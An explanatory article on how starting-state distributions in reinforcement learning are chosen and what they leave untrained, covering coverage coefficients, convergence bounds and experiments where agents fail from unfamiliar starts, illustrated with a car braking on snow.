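# Who sets the starting states in reinforcement learning, and what that leaves untrained and untested

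## Starting states and who can choose them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a *state*, its present situation, and takes an *action*. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent picks actions by a rule called its *policy*, which training adjusts to earn more reward. In chess the state is the board position, an action is a legal move, and the reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of course slides, treats conversation the same way. The state is whatever the speakers have said so far, so a prompt can be the starting state of a language model.

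Training is usually divided into *episodes*, such as one game of chess or one drive along a road. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. When an episode ends, a *reset* puts the agent back into a starting state, and the next episode begins. The agent keeps everything it has learned. In the experiments of *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), sending agents back to the start in the middle of an episode sped up learning, even though these resets left every learned value in place and changed only which states the agents visited.

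The *starting state* is the situation in which an episode begins, and the *starting distribution*, written p₀, gives the probability of each one. If V(s) is the return that a policy earns on average from starting state s, then training tries to maximise

J = Σ p₀(s) · V(s),

where the sum runs over all starting states. J is an average, and rare starts hardly move it. An agent that always fails from a start that comes up once in a thousand episodes can still succeed in 99.9% of them.

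### The starting distribution belongs to the problem

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define an episodic problem by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, starting distribution (p₀) and the states that end an episode. The definition does not include the learning algorithm. Anyone who changes p₀ therefore gives the agent a different problem, even if the physics, rewards and training code stay the same.

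The choice of starting states matters because J counts only what happens from those states onward. A policy can be perfect by that measure and do anything in states it never reaches. This is true even in a finite problem with a fully visible state, where some policy is best from every state at once, whatever p₀ is. Agents also get uneven practice in the states they do reach. The slides from McGill University include a random walk along a row of 1,000 positions, where every episode begins at position 500 and each step jumps up to 100 positions left or right. The walk spends about 1.37% of its steps at position 500, roughly ninety times the share at either end position (about 0.015%).

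The people who train an agent don't have to start it from p₀, the distribution they will score it on. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, keep p₀ for the score, train from a different distribution, and check robustness on a third. They do this because p₀ can give very little weight to rare states that the whole task depends on. In their test maze, these states lie on a narrow passage between pits of lava. They add that doing well from p₀ does not imply doing well from other starting states. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some starting distributions make the test task so unlike the training task that no learning algorithm can do well on it.

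Episodes often differ in more than the agent's position. A *level* is one complete setting of an environment's free parameters, including its starting state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this variation with a "context" that changes only between episodes. Its usual example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels come from numbered seeds. Agents train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range.

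*Domain randomisation* means training on random levels from a fixed distribution. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the usual version, in which the designer sets a lower and an upper bound for each parameter and the simulator picks a value uniformly between them at the start of each episode. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) does this for a drifting car, varying its tyre parameters, its initial conditions and the path it has to follow. The *support* of a distribution is the set of starting states or levels that it draws with non-zero probability. Designers who use domain randomisation hope that the real world lies somewhere in the support, which *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states formally.

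### A car, a bend and two parameters

For example, a car might learn to drive a road with one bend. The road's grip and the car's speed at the start of the episode define a level. Grip is the friction coefficient μ, say 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on snow. The bend has a radius r of 50 metres and begins 100 metres from where the car starts. The tyres can hold the car in the bend up to a speed of √(μ·g·r), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². This limit is just under 20 metres per second on dry asphalt and just under 10 on snow.

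A car that starts at 20 m/s on the dry road therefore hardly needs its brakes, and neither does one that starts at 10 m/s on snow. A car that starts at 20 m/s on snow needs 77 metres of full braking out of the 100 available, so it has to begin almost at once. An agent that has practised fast starts on dry roads and slow starts on snow has met both grips and both speeds, and it has never had to brake hard. (Above about 22 m/s on snow no policy can save the car, and it would be odd to count those levels against the agent.)

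*VLM-CASE* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in driving controllers that do not use reinforcement learning. On snow, the controllers that did not adapt to grip completed 6 of 18 runs. They succeeded at the lowest speed on each map, but at every higher speed they held that speed until they slid out of the lane.

The *training distribution* is the one the designer draws starting states from during training. Suppose it covers grip between 0.5 and 1.0 and starting speed between 5 and 20 m/s, drawn uniformly and independently. The *test distribution* supplies the levels used to measure the finished agent, which are often fresh draws from the same ranges. The *deployment distribution* consists of the conditions the car meets in use, which in January include snow. A perfect test score on grips of 0.5 and above is not direct evidence of how the agent handles a grip of 0.2. Lowering the bottom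 of the training range to 0.1 would include snow, but levels with grip below 0.25 and speed above 17 m/s would make up only one episode in thirty, so an agent that crashed in all of them and nowhere else would still succeed 97% of the time.

In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in a driving simulator that converts rainfall into tyre friction. One agent had trained only on dry asphalt, while the other took the condition of the road into account. On a wet road they reached their goals about equally often, so counting arrivals alone would not have distinguished them. But the peak braking needed to avoid a crash averaged 58.7 m/s² for the dry-road agent and 27.8 m/s² for the other. Even the lower figure is nearly three times gravitational acceleration, more than ordinary road tyres can deliver. Both agents' performance collapsed in hard rain, but there the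 simulator sets the friction coefficient to about 0.001, which would leave hardly any policy able to steer.

### Who makes the choice

At least five parties can decide where episodes begin, and several of them usually act on the same agent.

| Who chooses | What the choice is for | What tends to drop out, for the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The designer | Training that fits the budget and yields a useful agent | Conditions that nobody thought of or that the simulator cannot represent |
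| A teacher algorithm | Fast progress, by some score of the learner's results | Levels where that score is low, because the agent seems to have mastered them or never solves them |
| The learner itself | Reward, sometimes along with a safe way back to the start | Places it cannot drive back from, or has no reason to leave for |
| People whose data or requests supply the starts | Their own errands | Situations that people avoid, such as driving fast on snow |
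| An outside tester | Finding failures, or certifying that they are rare | Whatever a limited number of runs does not reach |

The designer is the first to choose the starting states. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) observes that people decide the form and range of a randomised distribution, which earlier projects had tuned by hand, and shows that these decisions strongly affect how the agent performs in the real world. In the racing experiments of *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more randomisation of friction made cars lap more slowly but stray less from the track, and the researchers chose a small amount as a compromise. A designer who cares mostly about lap times therefore has a reason to leave out slippery roads. The simulator can also rule out some starting states. The one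 that Zhu and colleagues built flattens every road, contains no parked cars and gives all wheels in a scene the same friction, so no episode there can begin at the edge of an icy patch.

A *teacher* is a process that picks training levels. When its choices respond to the learner's performance, the result is an *adaptive distribution*. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, list the distribution of initial states among the things a teacher can control, along with rewards, goals, environments and opponents. The stated aim is good performance on some set of target tasks at the end of training. That is hard to optimise directly, so teachers generally use a substitute, such as how fast the agent is improving, or regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own. A teacher also works within limits set by someone else.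 In the formal definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it can reweight the training levels but must give zero probability to everything outside the training set. The method of Mehra and colleagues, for example, chooses only among states from expert demonstrations, so no episode can start in a predicament that no expert got into. Within that set, it starts more episodes from states where earlier episodes ended quickly, on the assumption that a quick end signals danger, and it keeps a small minimum weight on every candidate so that none is ruled out.

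On physical machines the learner often sets its own starts, because a person would otherwise have to carry the robot back each time. *ReBound* (2026) describes a vehicle that learns fast driving on an indoor loop with no manual resets; people only place it on the course and swap its batteries. But an agent that is not reset may stay where the reward is. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) ran a simulated task in which the agent has to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, the agent that caught the ball kept it there, collected the maximum reward, and never learned to catch it from below. They added a second policy that learns to undo the task so that the first can try again. This second policy also blocks any action from which it predicts it could not return. In a small grid environment, a stricter threshold for blocking cut the number of manual resets by 78%. Blocking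 also means that the agent gets little experience of the states it would most need help to escape, although the permitted region grows as the second policy improves.

Using recorded human behaviour also filters the starting states. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers from positions in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. Each agent's goal was the position the human driver had reached at the end of the nine-second recording. The agents reached 99.8% of their goals on 10,000 unseen scenes, but a human driver had reached the goal from every one of those starts, and the recordings contain few collisions or none. The agents were only partly robust to other kinds of scenes, though a few minutes of further training on those scenes brought them close to perfect. Bad weather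 probably narrows the data further, since Zhu and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which rain made drivers 23 to 29% more likely to slow down.

An outside tester, such as a regulator or an independent laboratory, has less reason than the designer to avoid bad news, but it can do only a limited number of runs, and a poorly chosen score can hide failures in those runs. In the snow tests of *VLM-CASE*, a run ended when the car left its lane. Most of the measurements for the failing controllers therefore came from the easy driving before the slide, and their average sideways error was 0.05 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the controller that finished the route.

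### Exploring starts

The oldest answer to these omissions is the assumption of *exploring starts*, under which every pair of a state and a first action has a non-zero probability of starting an episode. This keeps an agent from settling on an action too early. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest sees no results for the others, so it cannot discover that one of them is better. The assumption is easy to satisfy in blackjack, because the standard classroom version has 200 states and a program can deal any of them. Chess has on the order of 10⁴⁵ board layouts, too many to start from each one. With a real car, nobody can set up randomly chosen states, such as driving at 20 m/s on ice, thousands of times.

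If the starting distribution can change during training, a non-zero probability in every episode also doesn't guarantee that a state will ever be chosen as a start. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a simple example in which one start has probability 1/4 in the first episode, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The probability is never zero, but the chance that this start never comes up is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals one half. *Strict* exploring starts rule this out by requiring every starting probability to stay at or above a fixed positive minimum.

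Even when every start has a minimum probability of being chosen, the learner can end up in the wrong place. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) built an environment with three states and two actions in each: "move", which earns a reward of one, and "stay", which earns nothing. While the agent's policy was partly wrong, a rule chose nine in ten starts based on that policy, and the rest were drawn uniformly from all possible starts. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs settled at a point where moving and staying both had an estimated value of about 1.6, although always moving is worth about 5.3. This happened because of how the starts interacted with the learning rule, which changes an action's estimate less the more often it has been updated. The estimates for "stay" had been updated less often, so they kept changing in larger steps and pulled the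 agent away from the best policy whenever it got there.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe designed that rule to prevent convergence, and they prove that rescaling the step sizes restores it for this version of the algorithm, so the example does not show that adaptive starts fail in general. It does show that giving every starting state a minimum probability is not enough to guarantee convergence when the choice of starts depends on the learner. Practical teachers adapt to the learner so that they can spend episodes where it is weak. If the car keeps sliding off wet bends, the teacher sets more wet bends until the slides become rare. But a distribution that follows the learner's weaknesses may miss starting states that safety depends on, such as the fast start on snow, which the agent has not yet had a chance to fail.

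## What it means for starting states to cover a problem

Requiring a minimum starting probability for every state doesn't specify how large the minimum must be, or whether it should be the same for every state. Theorists usually address this by comparing the share of time an optimal agent would spend in each state with the probability that training starts there. If the share of time is far larger than the starting probability, the agent gets little practice in a state that matters for its return.

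### Restart distributions

The comparison goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which examines why agents that learn only from the states they reach on their own can take so long to learn. In one example, the agent starts at the left end of a row of states and the goal is at the right end. Two of its three actions move it left and one moves it right. With about 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no reward to learn from. Another example has only two states. The agent at first spends 20% of its time in the second state, but as it gets better at collecting reward in the first, its time in the second falls as low as one part in ten million, and learning there almost stops.

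Their remedy is a *restart distribution*, which lets training episodes begin from states the designer chooses, while the score is still computed from starts drawn from p₀. The probability of restarting in state s is written μ(s) (this μ is not the car's friction coefficient). If restarts are spread evenly along the row, about one episode in fifty begins right next to the goal. Restarting from chosen states requires less than a full model of the environment, but it usually can't be done with a physical robot.

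Kakade and Langford avoid training from p₀ alone because J is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". Their own algorithm changes the policy in small steps and stops when the average improvement still available falls below a threshold ε. The limit on the number of steps does not depend on μ, but the quality of the final policy does. With returns rescaled to the size of a single reward, the policy falls short of an optimal one by at most

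ε · D / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. D is the ratio that measures coverage.

### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call D the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Let d\*(s) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from p₀, with later steps discounted by γ. Then

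D = max over s of d\*(s) / μ(s).

The shares d\*(s) and the probabilities μ(s) each add up to 1, so D is never below 1. It equals 1 only when training starts in each state exactly as often as the optimal policy visits it. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that D is finite only if μ gives a nonzero probability to every state the optimal policy visits, and that D is at most the number of states when starts are uniform.

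Suppose a road consists of 100 states, one of them icy. An optimal driver spends 20% of its time on the ice and no more than 20% in any other state. If training starts on the ice with probability 0.001, the ratio there is 0.2/0.001 = 200. Uniform starts give every state a probability of 0.01, so the coefficient is 20. Starting in each state as often as the optimal driver is there would lower the coefficient to 1, but a designer who knew those proportions would already know a good deal about how to drive the road. Kakade and Langford suggest using any prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy visits. Expert demonstrations are one source of that knowledge, and Mehra and colleagues start training from states in them.

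### What poor coverage costs

Agarwal and colleagues connect the coefficient to training time for a simple method, *projected gradient ascent*. The policy is a table with one probability for each action in each state. Each update moves the table in the direction that raises the average return from μ fastest (the gradient), then adjusts the entries so that they are valid probabilities again. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the method finds a policy within ε of the best return once the number of updates exceeds

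64 · γ · S · A · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²).

For the icy road, with three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁴ updates with uniform starts and 7 × 10¹⁶ with the distribution that gives little weight to the ice. These figures are worst-case guarantees and aren't suitable for planning a training run. Xiao later proved a bound with lower powers of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, but it still grows with the square of D, so a coefficient ten times as large multiplies the number of updates in the guarantee by a hundred.

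An upper bound alone would not show that the penalty is real, because a better proof might remove it, so Agarwal and colleagues also give a lower bound. They use a chain of H + 2 states. Every episode starts at one end, the reward is at the other, and only one of four actions leads towards it. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, and every action some probability, then for long chains the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). At H = 1,000 that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy falls short of the best return by at least 125. The gradient for a state shrinks with the time the policy spends there, and this policy almost never gets near the reward. An algorithm that looks for a policy with a small gradient would therefore stop at this one.

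This is a limit on gradient-following methods. Agarwal and colleagues point out that exploration algorithms, which seek out states they have rarely visited, can solve the same chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length.

### The method that does not need coverage

*Natural policy gradient*, the method underlying the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO, seems to avoid the problem. It rescales the gradient to cancel the effect of how often the agent visits each state, so the policy improves as fast in rarely visited states as in common ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, which is 2,000 for the icy road. The formula includes neither the starting distribution nor the number of states.

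The theorem assumes exact gradients. Computing one requires knowing, for every state the agent can reach, exactly how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average behaviour there. That takes either the environment's full transition probabilities and rewards or unlimited experience from every reachable state, including those the agent visits once in a billion steps. The theorem therefore assumes we already have the information that good starting states are supposed to provide. It also doesn't cover states that can't be reached from p₀.

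The coefficient reappears in the guarantees once there are errors. If the policy is a formula with fewer adjustable numbers than the table has entries, as in a neural network, it usually can't fit every state. Agarwal and colleagues show, for policies built from linear features, that D then multiplies this fitting error in the guarantee. Noise from limited samples is a separate term, which depends on the features and need not grow with the number of states. Xiao analyses a wider family of methods that keep a full table but estimate its values from simulated episodes. For these, the number of samples in the guarantee grows with the cube of the coefficient, so raising the coefficient from 20 to 200 on the icy road would multiply the number of samples by a thousand.

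*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) also requires error-free learning for the result to hold. It adds that the coefficient is always finite over reachable states, because an agent that gives every action some probability will sometimes reach each of them. In practice, a finite coefficient can still be too large to be useful. On the chain, the ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the agent's own grows at least as fast as 4^H.

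### Coverage for return and coverage for safety

A state that the optimal policy never enters has d\*(s) = 0, so it adds nothing to the coefficient, however dangerous the state is. Suppose p₀ contains only fast starts on dry roads and slow starts on snow. The optimal driver never reaches a snowy bend at 20 metres per second, so training can leave out that situation and still have a coefficient of 1.

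This is correct if the aim is to earn return. Kakade and Langford prove that the gap in return between an agent and an optimal policy can be calculated by summing over only the states that the optimal policy visits. Each state contributes the amount the agent would gain there by taking the optimal action once and then carrying on as before. If the agent speeds up on snow and later crashes, the return lost in the crash is already counted in the state where it sped up. An agent that always slows down in time loses no return by not knowing how to stop a skid.

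But the agent's own choices are not the only way into a skid. Another car can hit it, or a human driver can hand over control at 20 metres per second on snow. *Safety coverage* is the share of starting states that could be made safe from which the agent does stay safe. Say the optimal driver passes through 30 of the 100 states on the road, another 50 are off its route but recoverable, and in the last 20 no policy can prevent a crash. An agent that drives perfectly in the 30 and crashes from all of the 50 earns the best possible return from p₀. Its safety coverage is 30/80, or 37.5%. (Measuring the recoverable set is hard in itself when nobody has a list of it.)

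A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence of safety. Minimizing it makes the problem worse, because the starting distribution that achieves D = 1 never places the agent in a state outside the optimal route.

Adding the dangerous start to p₀ makes it affect the coefficient, but only in proportion to the probability p₀ gives it. If that probability is 0.001, γ is 0.9 and the optimal driver leaves the state at once, then d\*(s) is 0.0001. Training could begin there in only five of every million episodes without raising the coefficient above 20. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to learn to handle the skid, which the coefficient does not measure.

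### Covering more states

Stricter coefficients account for more of the off-route states. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) and *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) use several of them. Each is again a largest ratio with μ(s) as the denominator, but the numerators differ.

| Coefficient | States that training starts must cover | Does the skid on snow count? |
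| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution mismatch | Those an optimal policy visits | No, if the optimal driver never skids |
| All-policy concentrability | Those that any policy can reach from p₀ | Yes, if bad driving can lead to it |
| Pushforward concentrability | Those that can follow any state and action, even if the agent cannot reach that state from p₀ | Yes, if any state at all can lead to it |

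None of the three accounts for a skid that starts only when another car pushes the vehicle, because the model of the environment leaves out such pushes. All three also weight states by how likely they are and ignore how much harm a failure there would do.

Stricter coverage does not make learning easy either. Li constructs problems where all-policy concentrability is at most 4 and the candidate policies include the best one, and proves that the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with episode length. The agent almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't recognise where it is and has to learn from rewards alone. From most restart states, the rewards look the same whatever it does, unless it guesses a long sequence of actions exactly right. With bounded pushforward concentrability, the growth is still exponential, but in the square root of the episode length.

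Covering extra states can make the trained policy worse. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which training sometimes starts from a state that no real episode can reach. The algorithm learns the last step first. The two options there have almost the same average return, so the algorithm can pick the slightly worse one by chance. If it does, the wrong first action then has the better average return over the training starts, and the finished policy loses more than one unit of return from the real start. The failure depends on both the unreachable state and a set of policies too limited to correct each step separately.

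Training for safety requires starting states off the optimal route, so anyone who does it knowingly accepts this risk. For instance, a small network that practises many emergency stops might brake too much on ordinary roads. That is a reason to check ordinary driving after adding such starts, but a weak reason to leave them out, since a policy that can tell emergencies from ordinary driving need not get worse at one to improve at the other.

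### Does it matter how often, or only whether?

One argument against worrying about proportions relies on a finite, fully visible problem having a policy that is best from every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a policy "uniformly optimal" and notes that its existence makes the starting distribution irrelevant to the description of the problem. If a policy with the best possible average return under μ were worse than the uniformly optimal policy from even one state in the support, its average would be lower. It must therefore be optimal from every state in the support, and so under any other distribution with the same support. On this view, a teacher that shifts probability between levels without dropping any to zero changes only how fast the agent learns.

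The proof is sound, but it needs exact optimality. Suppose the agent's average return is within e of the best. Its loss is zero or more in every state, so the loss at state s, multiplied by μ(s), can't exceed e. The loss at s is therefore at most

e / μ(s).

With e = 0.01 and μ(s) = 0.001 the bound is 10. If returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 anywhere, so the bound rules out nothing. The agent could fail completely from ten such states and still be within 0.01 of the best average. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 from a single one of them, training would have to bring e down to 0.0001. (Testers meet a similar ratio when they draw cases from one distribution to estimate failures under another.)

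Continued training can make e negligible, but it may take a very large number of updates. For a policy table with the common softmax form, in which every action always keeps some probability, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with exact gradients approaches the optimum from every state, provided that μ(s) is positive everywhere. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, times a constant that depends on the problem and can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state, uniform starts and exact gradients, in which the number of updates needed to bring the average gap down to 0.07 grows faster than exponentially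 with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The coefficient in this problem is no larger than the number of states, so poor coverage does not explain the slow training. Training is slow because the decisions form a chain, and the policy at each state can't converge until the policies at states closer to the reward have nearly converged.

The argument also holds only if the policy can act differently in every state. Kakade and Langford warn that within a restricted set of policies, the one that does best under μ may do badly under p₀. Suppose a car cannot sense grip, and braking late earns 1 on dry roads and 0 on snow, while braking early earns 0.8 on both. Late braking has the better average if snow makes up less than 20% of the starts, and early braking does if it makes up more. The optimal policy therefore brakes late when 10% of training starts are on snow and early when 30% are, even though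 the two training distributions have the same support.

Under a safety limit, the best policy can depend on how often episodes start in each state, not just on which starting states are possible, even when the state is fully visible and the policy is unrestricted. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, left and right, and a safety score whose average must not fall below zero. From the left state, the agent can stay, which gives 0 for both reward and safety, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. Every step in the right state gives 1 for both. If we count only the first step for simplicity, and half the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move from there because the safe starts on the right offset the safety penalty. If two thirds start on the left, it has to stay in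 half of those episodes.

Which policy is optimal can also depend on the starting state. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss a constrained problem in which the policy that is optimal from the initial state is no longer optimal from a state it can reach later. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which the agent prepares for the worst of several possible environments, and no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from both of two starting states.

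The two-state example matters most for the car, because limits on crashes usually apply to an average too. If a designer caps the average crash rate and then adds easy starts on dry roads, the agent can crash more often on snow and still meet the cap.

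## How agents behave from starting states outside their training

The bounds allow an agent to fail completely from a start it has hardly practised, but they don't show that it will. A neural network applies some of what it learns in one state to similar states, so a driver trained on dry and wet roads might cope with snow the first time it drives on it. Since 2017, several research groups have tested this by training agents in the usual way and then starting them from different states.

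### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by which policies reach them from the usual starting states. An *on-policy* state is one the trained agent reaches by following its own policy. An *off-policy* state is one the agent does not reach but some other policy would. An *unreachable* state is possible under the environment's rules, but no policy reaches it. A policy counts as reaching a state only if the probability of entering it is above a small threshold, since a policy with any randomness can occasionally end up almost anywhere.

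Suppose every snowy training episode starts the car at 10 m/s, 100 metres before the bend. If the car accelerated as hard as the grip allows, it would reach 17 m/s after 48 metres and could still just brake in time. A careful agent never does that, so that state is off-policy. A speed of 20 m/s with 100 metres to go is unreachable, but a human driver could hand over the car in that state. If the designer trains only on grips of 0.5 and above, every snowy state is unreachable, because the agent can't change the road's grip.

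Witty and colleagues count an agent as performing well in a state s if

|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v(s) < β,

where v̂(s) is the return the agent predicts, v(s) is the return it gets, v\*(s) is the best achievable return, and δ and β are small. Most published scores check only on-policy states. Unreachable states make a cleaner test of generalisation than off-policy ones, because an outside evaluator often can't tell which off-policy states an agent happened to visit during training.

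### Small edits to a familiar game

In the Atari game Amidar, a player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and scores the first time it covers each one. Touching any of five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game with a board they could edit, and trained a deep Q-network on it. This is a neural network that estimates the return of each action from the screen image and takes the action with the highest estimate. Every training episode began from the same position, and the enemies followed the same schedule.

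To produce off-policy starts, the researchers let the agent play for between 100 and 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also had it take over partway through games played by four people and by agents with different training or smaller networks. To produce unreachable starts, they edited the board before play began. They removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments as if the player had already covered them, or moved the player.

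In one example, filling in a single segment left the agent slightly closer to finishing the board, but it earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. Across all the tests, filled segments and new player positions hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost before it had covered any segment. It also overestimated its return from off-policy and unreachable starts, whereas from the usual start its errors were small and split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

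The edited boards were not inherently much harder. An agent trained from the beginning with filled segments earned 77% of the baseline reward, and one trained with random player positions earned 90%. An agent trained with enemies missing earned only 14%, but its training probably went wrong, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. The researchers did not search for starts that would make the agent fail, and a tester who did would probably find some where it does even worse.

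More varied starts worked best of the remedies tested. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much reward as the original agent when started from human positions and from the edited boards. Shrinking the network helped less, and training for longer made the agent slightly worse at coping with changes.

Amidar is a severe case, since a fixed start and a fixed timetable let an agent score well by learning one route, but agents show the same weakness in other games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the memory of 17 Atari games to produce about thirty variations, most of them meant to be easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. Every learning algorithm they tested lost a large part of its score over the full set.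 They also had ordinary people practise 15 of the games for 10 to 15 minutes each and then play a variation. People did better on 13 of the variations and worse on two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from the screen image alone, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average over the full set stayed above that of expert human players.

Agents fail partly because they rely on shortcuts. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. When the paddle stops moving, they miss the ball. Most of the variations change a game's rules or appearance for the whole episode, so they test more than the starting state. A few, such as shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, come close to changing only the start. An agent can also fail in a different way, by competently pursuing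 the wrong goal from a new start.

### Walkers that cannot get up

Simulated robots had shown a similar problem a year before the Amidar experiments. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard movement tasks of OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. The walker starts upright, in nearly the same pose each time, and the episode ends if it falls. The trained walker walked very well from that pose, but a small push could knock it over, and then it lay there because it had never practised being on the ground. A simulated swimmer could not turn if someone changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory centric" because they are good only close to the path they usually follow.

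To train more general policies, the researchers started the walker face down in some episodes and gave the swimmer random headings. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell, added rewards for holding the body up or facing the right way, and changed the robots' mass and strength. The walker and a one-legged hopper learned to get up and keep moving.

Because so many things changed at once, the most useful evidence about starting states comes from comparing three training set-ups for the walker and hopper. One kept the rule that ended episodes at a fall, another dropped the rule but kept the narrow starts, and the third dropped the rule and widened the starts. The researchers then pushed each robot for half a second, which they had never done in training, and measured how far it travelled. The agents trained with wide starts did best, so letting an agent fall during an episode does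 not fully replace starting some episodes on the ground. One likely reason is that once an agent walks well, it seldom falls and gets little practice at getting up.

Robot arms benefit from wider starts too, even on much harder tasks. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated arm to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer. Throughout training, they drew starts from the same mixture of four large collections: the gripper anywhere above the table, the gripper close to the object, the gripper holding the object in mid-air, and the object almost in its final place. Competing methods, which also had 100 successful demonstrations to learn from, made some progress when the object always began in one small patch of the table, but struggled when it could begin anywhere in an area 300 times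 as large. Pushes that barely affected the new policies quickly made the competing ones perform worse.

The rival methods differ in more than their starts, so this comparison alone can't show how much the starts contributed. When Yin and colleagues changed only the range of grasps in the table-leg starts, a smaller range led to slower learning and a lower success rate. Wide starts also need a lot of computing. With fewer simulations running in parallel, the arm learned to finish the task from nearly complete positions but not from the beginning. Wide starts don't ensure that a policy works as well on a real robot as in simulation, either. After the researchers converted the policies to work from camera images, a real arm succeeded in 85% of attempts at peg insertion, 56% at the table leg and 15% at the drawer, although the same drawer policy had succeeded in 84% of attempts in simulation.

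Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and mostly learn by imitating demonstrations. Their performance can also depend heavily on the robot's starting state. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's initial state were among the most damaging. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) reports that the average robustness score of two models ranged from 13.6 to 89.0, depending on how the testers changed the initial state. A robot that copes with one unfamiliar starting state may therefore fail badly from another.

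### Training with few resets

Frequent resets are one reason agents practise so few states, because an agent sent back to the start every few hundred steps can't get far from it. But simply removing the resets can let an agent stay where it already gets reward, as the ball-in-cup task showed, so most methods that avoid resets train a second policy to undo the task.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' version, this reset policy earns reward for returning to states that are common under the starting distribution, such as standing upright. It blocks an action and takes over when its expected return after that action is below a threshold. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this expected return estimates the chance that a reset will succeed. If the reset policy then fails a set number of times in a row, the program triggers a manual reset.

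The method depends on value estimates in unfamiliar states, the kind of estimates that were too high in Amidar. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train 20 networks and normally cancel an action if any of their estimates is below the threshold. With a single network, an arm learning to push a puck failed at the task and still needed many manual resets. With the full method, it matched the reward of ordinary training with half the manual resets. A cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. All of these experiments were in simulation, where a fall does no damage. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, so it still makes mistakes early in training.

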